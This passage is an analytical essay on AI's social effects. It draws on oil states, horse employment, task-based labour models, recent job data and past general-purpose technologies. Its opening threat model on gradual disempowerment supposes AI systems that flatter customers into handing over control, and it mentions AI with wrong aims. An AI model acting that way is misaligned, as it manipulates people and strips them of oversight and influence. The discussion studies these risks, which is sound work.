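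Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, wrote the most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but argues that humans would still own the machines unless AI systems acquire property. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still choose which films to watch, so culture would have to appeal to them.

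Davidson also doubts that competition would force the heads of the leading states and AI companies to give up control, since there are only a few dozen of them and honest AI advisers could warn them and help them cooperate. He expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its developers want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

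For most people this is little comfort, because they lose their influence in both versions. Defenders of the original paper also reply that people can keep legal ownership but have little control, like an heir who owns a fund she can't understand, managed by an AI whose trades nobody can follow. Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of the scenario himself and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about twenty companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and those who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority.

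### States that live on oil

Some governments already have an income that hardly depends on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country funded mainly by payments for its oil or minerals a *rentier state*, and the harm that such wealth may do the *resource curse*. If rulers treat people well because they need their taxes, rulers with oil should treat people worse. The general historical record lacks variation in how much rulers depend on their citizens' work, and these states come closest to supplying it.

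Much of the evidence fits. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reports that no country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy since 1960. It also cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil made countries less democratic. Smaller studies have tested the mechanism. In a field experiment in Indonesia, people monitored their officials more closely when the researcher emphasised taxation, but not when she emphasised windfall revenue. In Brazil, towns that received oil money reported spending more on public services, but much of the money went missing.

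A correlation across countries could have other causes, such as the politics of the Middle East. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) compared oil producers with other countries before and after a change in who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and the profits went to the rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if the threshold is set at $500. The producers had oil in both periods, which suggests that the rulers' new income made the difference.

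Others dispute the curse altogether. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign of it. Andersen and Ross reply that no country produced much oil before 1918 and that few governments kept the profits before the 1970s, so the effect couldn't have appeared for most of that period. When they let the effect of oil change around 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's own model, they found the curse.

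Smith and Waldner make a stronger objection in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, arguing that the political curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the small states on its eastern shore create a survivorship bias. Oil helped these sheikhdoms remain independent, while similar places without oil were absorbed into larger countries and dropped out of the data, so researchers have no similar state without oil to compare with Qatar. After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner find no general curse. They point out that Indonesia and Latin America's oil producers became democratic, and suggest that oil may have helped some new democracies last.

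The disagreement is mostly about how widely the resource curse applies. Since the 1970s, oil has probably helped dictators stay in power in some places. Ross considers its effect on existing democracies unsettled, because few democracies have much oil. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared each of 12 countries with a weighted average of similar countries that had no oil shock. In the long run, most of the 12 became less democratic than their comparison group, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

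Dictators with oil also differ in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that rulers who fear a revolt spend more on welfare, and Oman's sultan had fought a rebellion in the south for his first five years in power. Fear of revolt may therefore give even a ruler who doesn't need taxes a reason to provide for the population. Drago and Laine doubt that it would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and use autonomous drones against an uprising.

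Oil states are an imperfect comparison for AI, which could turn out either worse or better for people. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and engineers, and their oil will run out, so they have some reason to educate people. A government with advanced AI might have neither reason. But oil only brings in money, while AI could also supply medicine, housing and teaching so cheaply that a small share of its output would keep everyone comfortable.

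The oil evidence weakly supports the view that being needed protects people. If a reader thinks this mixed pattern is one and a half times as likely if that view is true as if it is false, a 50% belief in it rises to 60%. Someone persuaded by Smith and Waldner would raise it less.

### What could outlast the need for people

Constitutions, ownership and elections might still protect whole populations after AI has taken over most work. Pensioners do little paid work, but rich countries spend around 8% of national income on public pensions. Shareholders who have never worked receive dividends because courts enforce their property rights whether or not the shareholders are useful. These arrangements began when people had bargaining power, and they continue for individuals who have lost it.

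Democracies have proved durable. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) concludes from evidence covering 1920 to 2019 that economic development and competition between parties have usually protected democracy, even from determined demagogues. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the political scientist Daniel Treisman uses historical data to estimate the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States. His estimates are extremely low, and far below those for any democracy that has failed.

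But these studies also have the problem of the constant factor. Every democracy in them needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and sometimes fight, so the data can't show whether elections would survive without that need. Pensioners, too, live among workers who are their children and who expect to grow old themselves, so those workers have reasons to support them. Norway, the optimists' favourite example, shows that a strong democracy can manage a windfall, with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. But only about 30% of its government revenue comes from oil, so the government still needs its taxpayers.

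The citizens of Qatar may be a closer match. They make up roughly a tenth of the country's population and live in comfort and security on gas revenue and the work of migrants. They have little economic importance, and they can't vote their ruler out. If advanced AI led to something similar for everyone, people would disagree about whether it had turned out well.

People could also act before they lose their bargaining power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice what is happening and organise against it, as people have with many earlier technologies. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps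 before the most advanced systems exist, because people will react to what they think is coming.

The scenarios do have this gap, but past resistance often worked because someone needed the people who resisted. Strikers stopped factories, and conscripts could refuse to fight. Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, when people will understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help, but by then they may also have less power to act.

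Drago and Laine propose tracking how far this has gone by watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil provided about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If a government came to get most of its revenue from AI companies, it would depend on its citizens' work about as little as the Saudi government does.

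## What does the history of work and horses predict for human labour?

Governments and employers will go on needing people unless machines can do nearly all work more cheaply. Machines have taken over most of what people did for a living in 1800, and people found other work. Horses also stayed in demand through decades of new machinery. Then engines became able to do all the work horses did, and within fifty years most working horses were gone.

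### People moved to new work

Around 1900, about 40% of American workers worked in farming. Under 2% do now, because tractors, fertilisers and better seeds let each farmer produce far more. The children of farm families went to work in factories, offices, shops and hospitals, and the loss of farm jobs did not cause permanent mass unemployment.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared job titles in US census records over eight decades to measure how much of today's work is new. About 60% of people working in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, such as mental-health counsellor or wind turbine technician. This figure somewhat overstates the change, since a new title can describe an old job under another name or a narrower speciality within one.

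Autor and colleagues used patents to separate inventions that help people do a job from inventions that do part of it for them. Helpful inventions raised demand for workers in an occupation, and automating ones lowered it. The researchers also found that the loss of demand from automation has grown over the last four decades, but the gain from helpful inventions has not.

People can find new work even after machines take over the occupation that employed most of them. But when most of the new jobs appeared, no machine could do them. When hospitals began hiring mental-health counsellors, for example, only people could do the work.

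### Horses were in demand until about 1915

Economists call an input a *complement* if it makes another input more valuable, and a *substitute* if it replaces the other. For most of the nineteenth century, machines were complements to horses. Railways carried goods between towns, but people still needed horses and carts to move the goods at each end. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. The number peaked at about 26 million around 1915. Cars, lorries and tractors were substitutes, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained.

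The economist Wassily Leontief used this history in 1983 to argue that people's role in production would shrink in the same way. The economic historian Gregory Clark made the comparison more exact in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after the industrial revolution, and fewer than 2 million by 1924. Clark pointed out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but this wage no longer paid for the horse's feed.

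Horses also had a long record of surviving new technology. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, they had been central to the English economy for six centuries before 1900, and the number of horses per person had held steady or risen. Every prediction that they would be replaced was wrong except the last. A forecaster using that record in 1900 would have been confident about the horse's future, so a similar record for people is weak evidence that they would stay employed if a machine could do everything employers hire them for.

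Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, objects that horses basically had one job, whereas people have thousands. He also points out that demand for human labour would reach zero only if none of the money anyone spent went to a human worker at any stage, even to the person who cleaned the building where the product was made. That is hard to imagine, but demand for horses never fell to zero either, and by Clark's reasoning workers are in trouble long before that point, once the remaining work no longer pays enough to live on. Albrecht's point about the variety of human jobs is stronger. That variety protects people well against machines that each do one thing, such as looms or tractors, but much less against advanced AI, which by definition could do most kinds of thinking.

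### Old tasks and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model that covers the histories of both human work and horses. They treat production as many tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. This reduces the demand for labour, but it also makes goods cheaper, so people buy more and firms need more workers for the remaining tasks. New tasks also raise the demand for labour if they go to people.

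Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. People do 60 of them, so workers receive 60% of all income. Machines then take over 12 of those tasks, and workers' share falls to 48%. If output rises from 100 to 125 as a result, workers' total pay stays at 60, because 48% of 125 is 60. Their pay rises if output grows by more than that and falls if it grows by less. Now suppose 30 new tasks appear. If people do all of them, they do 78 of the 130 tasks and their share returns to 60%. If machines do all of them, people do only 48 of the 130 and their share falls to 37%.

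American farm workers did well in the end because, unlike horses, they could do new tasks such as repairing cars and selling petrol. People also differ in which new tasks they can do, and a 55-year-old coal miner may be unable to take the new software job that his niece finds easily. In a 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the effects of automation and new tasks on demand for labour in the United States almost cancelled out in the forty years after 1947. They estimated that in the thirty years after 1987, automation reduced demand about twice as fast as new tasks restored it. Autor and colleagues also found that automation has become more damaging.

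Engineers used to need years to design a machine for each new task, so people could earn a living doing the task in the meantime. If a firm invents a task in 2035 and a general AI system can learn it the same afternoon, the task adds to output but does not increase demand for human labour.

### Why people could keep jobs and still not earn a living

Many economists reply that people will have work even if AI is better than people at everything. Their reason is *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade. Suppose an AI system can write 60 reports or teach 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. The AI system is better at both, but it could write six reports in the time it takes to teach a lesson, while the person could write only one. Total output is therefore higher when the person teaches and the AI system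 writes.

The argument is correct, but it does not establish how much the person earns. Suppose an hour of the AI system costs $300, and at that rate a report costs $5 and a lesson costs $30. A school will then pay a person no more than $30 for a lesson. The person can earn $5 an hour by writing reports, so their hourly pay will be between $5 and $30. Both limits fall as AI gets cheaper.

| Price of an hour of AI | Least a person can earn per hour | Most a person can earn per hour |
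|---|---|---|
| $300 | $5 | $30 |
| $150 | $2.50 | $15 |
| $60 | $1 | $6 |

The most a person can earn per hour is the price of an hour of AI multiplied by the time AI needs to do an hour of the person's work, here a tenth of an hour. If the person needs $15 an hour to live, this limit falls below that once AI costs less than $150 an hour. The limit would also fall if the AI worked faster. At 20 lessons an hour instead of 10, it would be $15 even if the price stayed at $300.

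This might not happen if AI's time stays expensive because it has such valuable uses. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the idea that a superintelligence might trade even with ants if they freed some of its time for more valuable work. How long the price stayed high would depend on how quickly firms could build more chips and power stations.

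The cost of living might also fall. If AI made food, medicine and housing very cheap, $5 an hour might be plenty. The danger is greatest for necessities that nobody can make more of, most obviously land. Around 1915, American farmers used about a quarter of their cropland to feed horses and mules. Once they had tractors, they could use that land to grow food for people instead, so a horse had to be worth more than the crops its feed displaced. People might similarly have to compete with data centres for land and electricity.

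### What economic models predict after full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what happens if AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. This is a stronger assumption than just that AI will be advanced, since advanced AI might still need people for physical tasks. Restrepo, who is on an advisory council at Anthropic, separates *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and running a restaurant may be supplementary.

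In his model, AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. The number of people is limited, so if they specialised in some bottleneck and left the rest to AI, as comparative advantage might suggest, their part of production would stay the same size while everything else grew. The economy can avoid that shortage only by using AI there as well. People can still do supplementary work without AI, but they will be paid no more than it would cost to have AI do it.

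Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. By the higher estimate, 8 billion people would supply about 10^28 operations per second. If the world's computers reached 10^30 and income were divided in proportion to computing power, workers would receive less than 1% of it. By a 2023 estimate, the world's computers could perform about 10^21, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so this outcome looks remote. It would arrive sooner if AI could do a job with less computation than a brain uses.

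Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If the economy uses workers efficiently, they must add at least that much to output, and competitive firms would pay them what they add. The result applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose a great deal. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, people in the zone would have to outbid AI firms for it, and wages could fall below their old level. Restrepo answers that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land, which horses did not.

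*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates four speeds of automation. AGI here means AI that can do every task people can.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Gradual | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
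| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Fast, then slow again | Lose ground, then start growing again |

After the collapse in the baseline scenario, output grows by 18% a year, but a worker earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Wages can collapse before the last task is automated because displaced workers crowd into the few tasks that remain. According to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), automation lowers wages, while investment in buildings, tools and machines raises them by making the remaining workers more productive. If automation is too fast, investment can't keep up and wages fall.

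These results look more pessimistic than Restrepo's partly because workers in Korinek and Suh's model need capital, which takes time to accumulate. Automated production can attract the capital that workers would have used, much as it might take their land. Restrepo also expects a rough transition if progress in algorithms, rather than a shortage of computing power, limits how fast automation advances. Workers whose skills AI can't yet copy would earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when AI learned the last of their tasks.

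Neither model shows which scenario is likely, because both assume a speed of automation. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise for ever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. The history of farm workers looks like that scenario, but so did the history of horses up to 1900.

### How people differ from horses

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought Leontief had missed several important differences. Unlike horses, people can own machines, vote and revolt. But Leontief had seen the point about voting, and *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) quotes his remark that horses with votes might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress". People would have to use this power while they still had it.

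Unlike horses, people can own capital, and income from it could support them even if wages fell to almost nothing. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil revenue, which was $1,884 each in 2014, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest something similar for income from robots. At present, though, ownership is far too unequal to replace wages. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population generally owns around 5% of a country's wealth. If almost all income came from capital and ownership did not change, half the population would share about 5% of that income. People would need to redistribute shares or tax shareholders.

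Some buyers also want a human to do the work. People go to see actors on stage and watch human chess players, although computers have played better chess since the 1990s. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. They probably wouldn't, but they mainly want the child to get well. Someone who goes to a friend's concert wants the friend to be playing, which computing power can't provide, so the cap on wages doesn't apply there.

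Spending of this kind could raise workers' total income even if it were a small part of the economy. Suppose workers today receive half of an economy worth 100. If the economy grew to 1,000 and a tenth of that was spent on services that only people could provide, workers would receive 100, twice as much as before, although their share would have fallen from 50% to 10%. However, most of the money might go to a few famous performers, and the amount would depend on the tastes of the people who owned the machines.

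Physical work could also keep labour scarce for some time. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that no robot could clear a table as well as a restaurant busboy, and that people would keep an advantage in many kinds of work for at least a decade. They also thought people had better common sense and were better at finding useful new ideas in most fields. The claim about new ideas looks weaker now, at least in mathematics, where AI has helped produce new results. Plumbers, nurses and electricians still do work that robots can't, and their pay might rise sharply if AI made everything except their labour abundant. But former office workers would compete for the same jobs, and the shortage would end once someone built a good enough robot. The need for physical work is therefore a reason to expect slower and possibly gentler change.

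### Young workers in 2025 and 2026

Neither the history of work nor that of horses predicts that AI would already have caused mass unemployment. The number of American horses rose for about thirty years after Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886. Data on people whose tasks current AI does well are more useful.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed monthly records up to September 2025 from the largest American payroll company. After adjusting for firm-wide changes, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. For example, if young workers' employment had grown by 5% in less exposed occupations, it would have fallen by about 12% in highly exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady, and pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations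 where AI mostly does the task itself instead of helping a person do it, as the task model would predict. In August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, by the same economists, reported that the gap had widened to 19%.

Other causes could explain part of this. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just before firms began using language models, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Young people are easy to cut because a firm can stop recruiting. Firms may also have become less willing to train beginners who work from home. The result still holds when technology firms are left out, and when occupations that people can do remotely are left out, which makes these explanations less convincing but doesn't rule them out. *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in France, with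 permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 falling more in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively did not employ noticeably fewer people overall.

Unemployment data do not yet show the same problem. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at American graduates in June, July and August 2026. Their unemployment was no higher than in earlier summers and had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the result. Fairlie and Wu found some link between unemployment and jobs that can be done remotely, so remote work is another possible explanation.

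Both findings can be true. If a graduate fails to get a programming job and becomes a sales assistant, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but the graduate isn't unemployed. Farm families adjusted in roughly this way, though a sales assistant may earn and learn less than a programmer.

There are also early signs of new work. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for it. These were roughly 40 and 75 people, who had to judge the cause themselves. A graduate whom nobody hired may never learn that a firm had used AI instead. Some of the new jobs could also be short-lived, since AI can increasingly label data itself.

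### Labour's share of American income

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure, which is also at its lowest since it began in 1947. It covers non-farm businesses and includes an estimate for self-employed people's work.

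Most of the fall came before generative AI. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the Bureau's figure at 63.9% at the start of 2000. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So at least 7 of the 11 percentage points lost since 2000 were gone more than a decade before ChatGPT. The usual explanations for that earlier fall are weaker unions, factories moving abroad and older kinds of automation. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, adds the growing market power of a few large firms as a possible cause of further decline, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

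The fall has recently sped up a little. Figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) show that the share dropped by 1.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.2% the year before. But workers have not become poorer on average. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, reports that output per hour rose by 2.9% in the year to early 2026 and hourly pay, after inflation, by 1.4%. Pay is growing more slowly than output, as it did in Britain during Engels' pause.

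If AI were already replacing workers across the economy, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), though an average over nearly seven years could hide a recent acceleration. AI could also be lowering labour's share of income without replacing anyone, because firms that sell chips and computing power make very large profits with relatively few employees. To separate the two effects, economists would have to check whether labour's share is falling fastest in the industries that use AI or in those that supply it.

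## What do steam, electricity and computing predict?

American output per hour was growing at roughly its usual rate in 2026, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. This is consistent with the history of steam engines, electric power and computers, which all took decades to make a clear difference to productivity. Economists call these *general-purpose technologies* because most of the economy uses them, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions. They are a much narrower reference class than "all technologies", and historians have measured how quickly they spread.

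### Does AI belong in the class?

In a 1995 paper, "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?", the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave three criteria for a general purpose technology: many industries use it, it has a lot of room to improve, and it makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. Screws are in nearly every machine, but they have hardly changed in a century, so they don't qualify.

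AI has partly met the first criterion. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that when the Census Bureau surveyed American businesses in early October 2026, about 24.6% had used AI in the previous two weeks, as had 27.6% of those in health care and social assistance. AI clearly meets the second criterion, since the length of task that models can complete has been doubling within months. It also seems to meet the third. Software firms have built code editors around language models, and OpenAI's engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere on pesticide advice for individual farmers.

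However, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought of these technologies as enabling ones, which open up opportunities but leave much of the inventing to their users. Factory owners who bought electric motors, for example, still had to work out where to put the machines. Users may put off this work until the technology improves, and its makers have less reason to improve it while users wait, so progress can be slow even when everyone would gain from faster progress. Advanced AI could do much of the users' inventing for them. It would then meet all three criteria but lack one of the features that slowed the earlier technologies.

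The class also has a selection problem, because economists usually give a technology this label after it has succeeded. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and a list of such technologies drawn up that year might well have included nuclear power. The histories therefore show how long the successes took, but not how often a promising technology succeeds. Only three cases are well studied, so comparing AI with them is closer to drawing an analogy than to using a base rate.

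### Steam

James Watt's improved steam engines went into commercial use in 1776. In a 2004 paper, "Steam as a General Purpose Technology", the economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated steam's contribution to Britain's economic growth. He used growth accounting, which weights the growth in steam machinery by its share of national income and adds the gains from better engines, railways and ships.

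| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in British output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

These figures imply that steam had raised output per worker by only about 1% by 1830, and that it added about 12% more over the next forty years. Early engines were expensive to run outside the coalfields, and in 1800 Britain still got over three times as much power from water as from steam. High-pressure engines spread around the middle of the century, and the cost of steam power fell by more than half between 1830 and 1870. Growth accounting leaves out some indirect effects, such as inventions that steam inspired in other industries, so the true contribution was probably larger. But those effects would have to be enormous for steam to have been important to national output before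 1830.

### Electricity

Thomas Edison opened his power station in Lower Manhattan in 1882. Seventeen years later, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, as the economic historian Paul David reported in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). They provided about half by 1920.

David's explanation begins with the steam-powered factory, where one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short and placed machines according to how much power each needed. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then be on one floor, with the machines arranged in the order of the work,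 and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the others. But tearing down a profitable mill just to get this layout made no sense, so the layout spread mainly as firms built new factories.

Productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors. That share is uncertain because firms were also adopting assembly lines and other new methods.

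### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War, but by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, while firms were buying computers in large numbers. Growth then returned to about 3% for a decade. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration.

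Computers, like electric motors, required new ways of working. The consultancy McKinsey studied the acceleration in 2001 and found that much of the gain in retail came from Walmart's methods of managing stock and stores, which its competitors had to copy or lose customers. Crafts doubted there had ever been a paradox. He found that even before 1995 computers were adding more to American growth each year than steam had added to British growth at its peak, so he thought people had expected too much too soon.

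Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain the delay with the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year, and the firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its processes around a new technology. Output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is an investment, like a new building, but national statistics mostly don't count it as one. If the 100 employees later produce $11.5 million, the statistics include the gain but not the investment that led to it. On a graph, the fall and the later rise look like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, adjusted for such hidden investment, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

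The theory is plausible, but it makes weak productivity figures easy to explain away. Flat growth could mean that firms are preparing for large gains or that no gains are coming. To tell these apart, researchers need to check whether firms are redesigning their work.

### How long was the delay?

| Technology | First commercial use | Clear effect on national productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
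| Steam | 1776 | 1830 to 1850 | 54 to 74 years |
| Electric power | 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | 1951, or 1971 for the microprocessor | 1995 | 44 or 24 years |

The delays may be getting shorter, but this depends on the starting date for computers. Their delay was much shorter than electricity's if counted from the microprocessor, but slightly longer if counted from UNIVAC, the first commercial computer in the United States. Delays of 24 to 74 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the large gains from AI between 2046 and 2096. If AI belongs in the same class as steam, electricity and computers, that range rules out a transformed economy by 2030.

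### Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, bases a theory about AI on this history. Narayanan's slides of the same title, from a talk at a World Bank conference, divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. The essay and the pair's later writing describe limits on speed at each stage.

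| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires slow experiments |
| Products | An AI code editor | A product has to work reliably, and mistakes can be costly |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Firms, professions and laws have to change, often together |

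Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers neglected neural networks, the method behind modern AI, for decades. The number of AI papers now doubles in under two years, but the pair cite a study of 241 academic fields which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. Some of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials, and societies limit how fast anyone can run them.

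Their example for products is the self-driving car. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Driving software also improves with practice, but a crash can kill someone, so companies could expand the practice only a little at a time, and development took more than two decades.

The evidence on early adoption comes from high-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals would behave, including software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Caution seems reasonable when the stakes are high. Epic, a health software company, made a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

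The September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology argues that earlier software has already sped up much office work, so the parts AI can do are often not the ones that cause delays. Some gains also cancel out. If AI helps lawyers on both sides write longer filings in less time, the case may not end any sooner.

### Who does what in their account

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do most mental work eventually, much as machines now do most physical work. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A very capable system has little power if people don't give it access to money, machinery or authority.

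The comparison with physical work only partly supports the idea that people will supervise advanced AI. Cranes replaced people who carried loads, but some of those people could become crane operators because cranes couldn't operate themselves. Advanced AI could do much of the supervising too. People might keep that work because the law requires it or because they don't trust machines with it, but a firm whose human supervisors slow it down would have a reason to use fewer of them. The history of general-purpose technologies can't show whether people would keep control of advanced AI, because people controlled all the earlier technologies.

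Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that the core of their thesis is the causal claim that AI affects society when people deploy it. They call this "a very weak claim" and think most people already accept it. They decline to predict what follows the world they describe. They regard the thesis as partly a prescription, since they expect people to have control and want them to keep it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were puzzled when interest in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They predict slow effects even if capabilities improve rapidly, so they say a weak or impressive model shouldn't change whether people agree with them. Their position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how people use AI, and what results from it, can test the prediction.

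### "Profoundly abnormal"

The best-known reply comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*. In that scenario, also published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. His reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, says the main disagreement is about self-improvement. He and his colleagues expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, producing systems that can overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

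Alexander also disputes the evidence of slow adoption. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying official software, when the boldest users will determine the pace. A doctor can consult ChatGPT without asking the hospital. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The users who matter most in his scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using AI and face little regulation, so the usual barriers would hardly slow them down.

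Doctors' use of chatbots shows how hard it is to measure AI adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The other side cites the share of doctors who use ChatGPT for some clinical decision. The two figures are compatible because that category is much broader than help with diagnoses, but each side has chosen the one that suits its case.

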